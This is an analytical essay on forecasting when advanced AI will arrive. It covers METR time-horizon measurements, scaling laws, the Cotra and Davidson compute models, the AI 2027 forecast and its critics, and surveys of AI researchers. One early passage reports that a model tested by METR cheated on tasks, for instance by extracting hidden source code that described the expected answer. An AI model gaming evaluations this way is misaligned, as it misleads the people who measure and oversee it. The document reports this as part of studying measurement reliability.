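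In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra term had made all the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. This made growth look faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the starting value by the full 20% would reduce the one-year forecasts from 19 and 93 hours to about 15 and 74, a small change compared with the effect of the choice of window.

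A worse problem was that the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR had released the new task set on 29 January, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The lowest of the three forecasts for November was 19 hours, so the task set could no longer confirm any of them.

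In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

- If they count as failures, it is 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40).
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400).
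- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The slowest trend gives 11 hours for the date of METR's report, and the fastest gives 28 hours. The same test runs could therefore show that the slowest trend was exactly right or that even the fastest was far too low. METR considers none of the three values robust.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can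 finish doubles about every 110 days.

OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September. Extending the three trends to that date gives horizons of 15, 24 and 49 hours, and the reported 40-hour week is closest to the fastest trend. But the new tasks differ from the old ones, and changing the tasks can change the same model's measured horizon. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. An increase of that size would raise the middle trend's 24 hours to 37. The reported result therefore counts against the slowest trend, but it can't show which of the other two is more accurate.

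### How precise the horizons are

METR's analysis in March shows how much a few choices can change a model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The analysis used about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. In another test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve of success rate against task length and moving the 50% point towards longer tasks.

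The human times are also rough. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It judges that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertain times and people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

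An error that lengthens every task by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The error still affects dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so a model could reach a 100-hour horizon three and a half months earlier or later than expected on the fastest trend, and nearly eight months earlier or later on the slowest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope.

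In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption in METR's method that multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using results for 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the measured growth in those years may therefore have required little improvement in ability, which is a reason to be careful about extending the trend to longer tasks.

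Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's time-horizon measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. The tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and the human sample is small and drawn from METR's peers. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. These objections are strong against reading a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work, but weaker against the trend, since models with longer horizons have also solved tasks that earlier models could not.

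### Scaling laws

Developers also extend trends against computation instead of time. A language model in training repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its average prediction error is its loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the computation. A simple scaling law is:

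loss = floor + a / computation^b

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Developers estimate all three constants from small training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

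Loss averages a huge number of small predictions, so sudden gains and stalls in particular skills tend to even out. Success at one task can change much more abruptly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Small models would all score near zero, and their scores would give little sign of the later rise.

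Multiple-choice tests add a further complication because a model's answer depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong option, which can't be determined from its overall loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

Several studies have measured how well forecasters can predict task scores anyway.

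- Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extended trends across a tenfold increase in computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for a score that combined many tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks.
- Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used small models that cost 1% as much computation to predict the scores of two larger ones. On four multiple-choice tests they came within 2 points. On four others the average error was 6.9 points.
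- Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely.
- Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried six methods on past results for 38 models. They then predicted that the best AI systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the start of 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5.

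An error of six points in a forecast made about a year ahead is good enough for many purposes. Forecasts were most accurate when they covered a combined score, a modest increase in computation or a short period. None of these studies supports predicting when a particular skill will first appear in a model that uses a thousand times more computation.

### Inputs, skills and effects

Forecasters can base predictions of computation and spending, two inputs to AI development, on more than past trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that computing trends follow from the economics of hardware and that investment reflects the expectations of people with money at stake. But even a good forecast of these inputs can be a poor guide to the skills AI systems will have.

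In 2025, leading AI systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, rose from about 5% to about 25%. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute this and similar gains largely to better training methods rather than larger training runs. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed most of the improvement.

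Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that an index of Anthropic's models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

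The choice of models matters as much as the choice of window. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that argument hard to defend. Outsiders usually have data only on public models, so they may not notice a change in the trend until months after it began.

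Predicting AI's effects from its skills is harder still. In the November update, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

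Better benchmark scores don't reliably predict greater use either. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 kinds of business department after the release of GPT-5.6. Departments tended to increase their use of the most capable models faster if scores for their tasks had risen more on a benchmark of professional work, but the correlation was only 0.34. That accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 departments, a correlation this size could easily be chance.

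Naam makes the most direct comparison between benchmark horizons and real work. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert in a field may need a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take.

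A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. If performance on real work grows as fast as the benchmark horizon, in a year and a half AI will be able to do at OpenAI what the benchmark implies it can do today. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If so, the delay is getting longer. Five months of data from one company is too little to estimate a doubling time for real work reliably, but any model that turns benchmark trends into a date for AGI has to assume one.

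## Modelling when a level of AI will arrive

To estimate when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI is improving and how much improvement is enough. An arrival model therefore combines a trend with a threshold, which is the value of some measure that represents the target level of AI, and with assumptions about what will speed up or slow progress.

### Cotra's biological anchors

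In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a long draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the amount of computation needed to train it as her threshold. Nobody knows that amount, so she used biology as a guide.

1. She estimated how much computation would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 in total. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10^41. Most of her weight went on anchors in between, which assume a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain does.
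2. She lowered the requirement over time, halving it every two to three years as algorithms improved.
3. She estimated the largest training run anyone would pay for. The price of computation halved every two and a half years, and spending rose from $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.
4. For each year, she worked out the probability that the affordable run would meet the requirement.

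The result was a median of about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose the threshold is 10^33 operations and a billion-dollar run in 2025 is equivalent to 10^27, after accounting for better algorithms. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. Cheaper chips and better algorithms each add 0.4 doublings a year and larger budgets add 0.5, for a total of 1.3, so the gap closes in about 15 years, in 2040. With a threshold 1,000 times lower, it closes in about 2033.

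The anchors are the weak part of the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that little can be inferred about one from the other. GPT-4 provides a rough test of the lowest anchor, which is based on a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the unadjusted figure for that anchor, yet GPT-4 did not transform the economy. However, Cotra had adjusted the anchor upwards and given it a weight of only 5%. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had adopted an easier target, AI that could automate AI research.

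### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He mainly wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do every task would take 10^36 operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10,000 times less. The model then simulates, in small steps, an economy in which companies spend money on chips, hardware research and software research. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up further advances. The tasks that still need people limit this speedup. Davidson gave even odds that AI would go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% in less than three years, and about a one in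 four chance that it would do so in less than one year.

A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, the rate in the simplified version of Cotra's model, that increase would take about ten years. Reaching it in three years requires an average of 4.4 doublings a year. The short takeoff therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed growth in investment and from AI's help with research. In 2023, nobody had measured how much AI would speed up research, or how much the remaining human tasks would slow progress.

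### The time-horizon method

The AI Futures Project used a more direct measure of ability. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, defined as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The method extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they reach a threshold.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, reconstructed the inputs from the published code. The starting horizon was 15 minutes at 80% success and the first doubling took 4.5 months. Two forecasters set different thresholds: 1.5 months of work for Nikola Jurkovic and 10 years for Eli Lifland. Each gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The code added a few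 months for the coder to become cheap, sped everything up to allow for AI's help with research, and repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range.

With the central inputs, and leaving out the last two adjustments, the sums are short enough to do by hand.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
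| 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the constant trend but only 8 months longer on the shortening one, so forecasts that use the shortening trend can give similar dates despite very different thresholds.

The full model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he wrote that his later date looked more accurate than the model's. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company and co-author of the forecast, expected the wait to be about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

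### How much the threshold matters

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. A threshold of one work-month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings above that, and one of ten work-years (20,000 hours) is 10.7.

| Threshold | Four months a doubling | Seven months a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| Ten work-years | 43 months (September 2029) | 75 months (May 2032) |

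More data on past models could narrow the choice between columns, but no data series can settle the choice between rows, because that depends on what a score on METR's tasks means for real work. Someone who thinks large projects are mostly chains of month-long pieces will choose the first row, while someone who thinks benchmark tasks leave out most of what makes a job hard will want a long horizon as a safety margin.

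The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which would take 17 months if the horizon doubled every four months.

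The threshold may not be a finite number. An AI system that could match people on tasks of any length would arguably have an infinite horizon. But METR's measure counts absolute success, and people also fail more often on longer tasks, so a system that matched them could still have a finite horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the unclear threshold as one of the method's "huge weaknesses", along with disagreement about the shape of the curve.

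### AI 2027 and its critics

The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the story, a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, none of them had a median as early as 2027. They presented the story as a plausible path, but many readers took it for a prediction.

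In May, Lifland revised the model after early feedback, and the revision lengthened his timelines somewhat. The most detailed criticism came in June from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the code line by line.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first one, or 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite whatever it was at the start and whatever threshold the forecaster chose. A Reddit user had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the simulation's most likely date was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. The 10% figure had a large effect on the answer, but the original model treated it as certain.

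The adjustment for AI's help with research had a different fault. When titotal ran it backwards in time, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution over that period was 3 to 30%.

The authors preferred a second method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used date ranges that each forecaster entered. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80% interval. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the dates in a table.

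The authors had also circulated a chart as their prediction, although the model had not produced it. Lifland compared the chart with actual runs of the model and agreed that it was unrepresentative. He removed one argument for the curve, promised several other corrections and released a revised model, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland still considered the model the least bad one available for AI timelines. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi welcomed the substance of the criticism but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

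The objection to the curve is hard to answer because the formula gives nearly the same date whether the starting horizon is minutes or nanoseconds, so it barely uses the data. A forecaster can still reasonably expect doublings to get faster. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves were nearly identical over the past, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

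### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 the authors compared their story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, but most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In their August review, they estimated the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged.

A pace can be converted into a date by simple division. The story began in April 2025 and reached automated coding about 1.75 years later. At 75% of that pace, automated coding would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 2.9 years and arrive in early 2028.

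The authors graded their own predictions and dropped some older ones between the two reviews, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. An average also doesn't show which predictions failed. The prediction that matters most to the rest of the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored far below the others, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood at the start. They count public attention to AI as their largest error. The story also had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened. Naam is harsher, and estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold.

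### How the dates moved

The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions since April 2025, and their milestones have also changed. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a harder target, exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

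| When | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2030 | First published model |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 | Several, including a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029; Lifland: about 2030 | Two new ways to set the threshold; little change in dates |
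| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors: probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the April shift. One is that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one. That is 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months at the pace he then assumed, so a change of opinion about the threshold could account for more than a third of the shift.

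The November revision was the largest. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

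They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the August model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate gave February 2027. That last method relies on a small share of the simulated futures from a model that its authors now say was wrong, for reasons they haven't established.

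The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from one company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the revision was in the right direction but gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability of under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline.

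### False precision and visible assumptions

Critics say that these models present guesses as calculations. The record partly supports them. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in one quarter of 2026, and Lifland's moved by about three years in another, so the month in any of these dates carried no information. A bad model can also be worse than none. Successive editions of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected that Soviet output would overtake American output, and kept postponing the date.

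Agreement between methods can add to the false precision. In August, three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three. They admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at one model's results before setting some of its inputs. They abandoned the dates three months later.

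The case for the models is that other people can find their mistakes, which is harder to do with a hunch. titotal could show that a curve did not depend on its starting point because the equation was in published code. Informal judgement also did no better in 2026. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a close observer of AI companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

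This second argument supports publishing models more than it supports believing their dates. It also depends on someone checking the models, and in this case that was a volunteer working in spare time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends the kind of scrutiny climate models receive, from institutions independent of the companies whose future is being forecast. Until that exists, a date from an arrival model is best read as when AI will reach the threshold if the model's inputs are right.

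### Changing one input at a time

A reader can test such a model without understanding all of it. *The practical value of flawed models*, for instance, treats the superexponential curve as doubtful and sets its probability to about zero in the *AI 2027* code. To run this kind of test, the reader writes down the central inputs and the date they give, changes one input to a value that an informed critic would defend, notes the new date, and restores the input before changing the next.

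The simple model from August 2026 suits this well. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
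|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04 (his rough lower bound) | 44 | April 2030 |
| Current uplift 4 (an Anthropic staff survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months (adjusted from Anthropic surveys) | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months (a slower guess) | 30 | February 2029 |
| Target uplift 32 (from the project's full model) | 25 | September 2028 |

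The model uses uplift because the threshold for uplift is less uncertain than the threshold for a time horizon, and the last row supports this choice. But the uncertainty is now in the starting value, so the most useful new evidence for this model would be a good measurement of how much AI currently helps engineers.

Changing inputs one at a time misses their combined effect, so modellers should also change the most influential ones together. An uplift of 4 with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives an arrival date of May 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 with a doubling time of 7 months gives October 2031.

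Changing the inputs will not reveal a fault in the threshold itself. A reader of the August update objected that even a very large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly but people still had to do the other 5%, the uplift would be 20, but the company could not lay those people off.

Another quick test is to run the model backwards. With Kokotajlo's central inputs, uplift should have been about 1.2 in September 2025 and 1.55 in early April 2026. Anthropic's surveys gave 1.25, which is close, and 4, which is far too high. Kokotajlo has reason to discount the 4, since employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but then he should discount the 1.25 as well.

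## Asking experts what they expect

The arrival models depended on inputs that a handful of people had guessed, such as how much AI already speeds up research. A survey collects guesses from hundreds or thousands of people, so no single guess determines the result. The result still depends on whom the researchers ask and how they word the questions. In surveys about AI, different wordings have produced answers more than fifty years apart.

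### Surveys and Delphi studies

In an ordinary survey, researchers choose a population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, ask each person the same questions separately, and combine the answers. They usually report the median, which has half the answers on either side, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. If three experts expect AGI in 2035, 2045 and 2300, the median is 2045, while the mean is 2127. A median can also include answers of "never", which can't be averaged.

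A Delphi study lets the experts learn from each other. RAND developed the method in the 1950s, and it usually goes like this:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. Each expert answers again, and may change their answer or keep it.
4. After two or three rounds, the organisers report the final answers and any disagreement that remains.

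Anonymity in a Delphi survey makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to back down. The answers usually move closer together, but this can be due to conformity as well as learning. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of AI.

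According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds of a large Delphi study in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 on current trends. With cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10%. The rounds did not produce agreement about priorities. When the organisers asked for each expert's top three concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

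An event would count as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused losses on that scale in 2005. A reader who pictures a million deaths will overestimate how alarmed the experts were. The research group's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), also warns against adding the 24 probabilities together, because the categories overlap.

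### Choosing the experts

The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other researchers do. Every choice of experts has a similar problem. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But university researchers were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow than researchers at the leading AI companies were. A survey on that question could therefore get a different answer by inviting more people from one group. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but many also have money and careers that depend on fast progress.

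Many of the people invited to take a survey don't reply, and a larger sample doesn't fix this if they think differently from those who do. About 10% of those invited responded to the latest large survey of AI researchers, part of a series run by the research group AI Impacts. The group's *FAQ* reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page, so people dropping out midway probably didn't change the results much. That figure doesn't cover people who never opened the invitation. Most of the groups that the survey team could compare in 2023 responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but people with strong views about AI's future could still have been keener to take part.

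### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times under Katja Grace. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the later two drew on six conferences and journals. The questions have stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Two of the questions are about human-level AI. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The second is when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the year by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

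| Survey taken | Responses analysed | Every task | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts did not publish the fourth survey until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake. The researchers think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication. They predate all the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

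The expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 years in the fourth. Most of the shift in the expected date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, which probably changed many researchers' minds. But the respondents also changed. Only about 6% of those in 2022 had taken part in 2016, and the 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the one before. The figures therefore reflect both changes of opinion and changes in who answered.

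A headline date also doesn't show how early the respondents thought AI might arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast from the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 10% forecast is more useful to someone preparing for AI to arrive unexpectedly early.

### Two wordings, two dates

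In 2023, respondents expected the full automation of occupations 69 years later than machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two questions in the table ought to have nearly the same answer, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first, since some tasks are not part of any job.

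The time companies need to adopt a technology doesn't justify the 69-year gap, because the occupations question asks when machines "could be built" to do the work, whether or not anyone uses them. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless describes the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. In its chapter on methods, it also pairs the gap with an easier definition of high-level machine intelligence from a different survey, which requires AI to do only most professions as well as a typical person. Both mistakes make the gap look more reasonable than it is.

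According to Portfolio, the fourth survey's researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. Someone who designs vision software has no particular reason to have a date for human-level AI in mind, so small cues can greatly change the answer. The occupations question comes after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may remind people of work that seems hard to automate.

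The wording of the question can even reverse the direction of change. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. Someone who saw only the second question would have concluded that researchers were becoming much more pessimistic about progress. Since 2022, the dates have moved earlier under both wordings.

Asking for a date and asking for a probability can also give different results. In an example Alexander gives from 2016, experts named 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes, but when asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026, they also said 50%. Consistent forecasters would have given a higher chance for the later year. AI Impacts asks some people for dates and others for probabilities, then pools the answers, which averages the two biases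 without showing which is closer to the truth.

Wording does not always matter this much. In 2023, AI Impacts used four different wordings to ask respondents about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, so the result didn't depend on one unlucky choice of words. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question, and the similar answers don't fully address that objection, because all four wordings could share the same fault.

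### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the predicted dates for human-level AI yet, but AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded these in June 2023 and calls the grading hard and subjective. He says three judges, whom he does not name, ruled on some of the milestones.

The 2016 forecasts did well. Alexander counts six milestones that AI reached earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. The dates in his table suggest six and at least eight, but neither count shows a strong bias. A fairer test leaves out milestones that weren't due yet, since so far those can only count as early. Eleven of the 32 milestones had median dates of 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached five of them, close to the half expected from a calibrated panel. The experts also named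 the right year for the history essay and for winning at poker.

The 2022 forecasts did badly. Within a year of the survey, nine of the 32 milestones had been reached ahead of their median forecast dates. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date was 2024. The stronger evidence is that eight of the nine arrived before the year by which the experts had given them a 10% chance. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 would be expected to arrive that early.

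AI had already reached some of those milestones when the researchers sent out the questions. For example, a poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the 2022 experts expected AI to be good enough in 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that, according to the judges, ChatGPT met. The experts had expected these to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended. Because one product met all five, these misses are closer to one mistake than to five.

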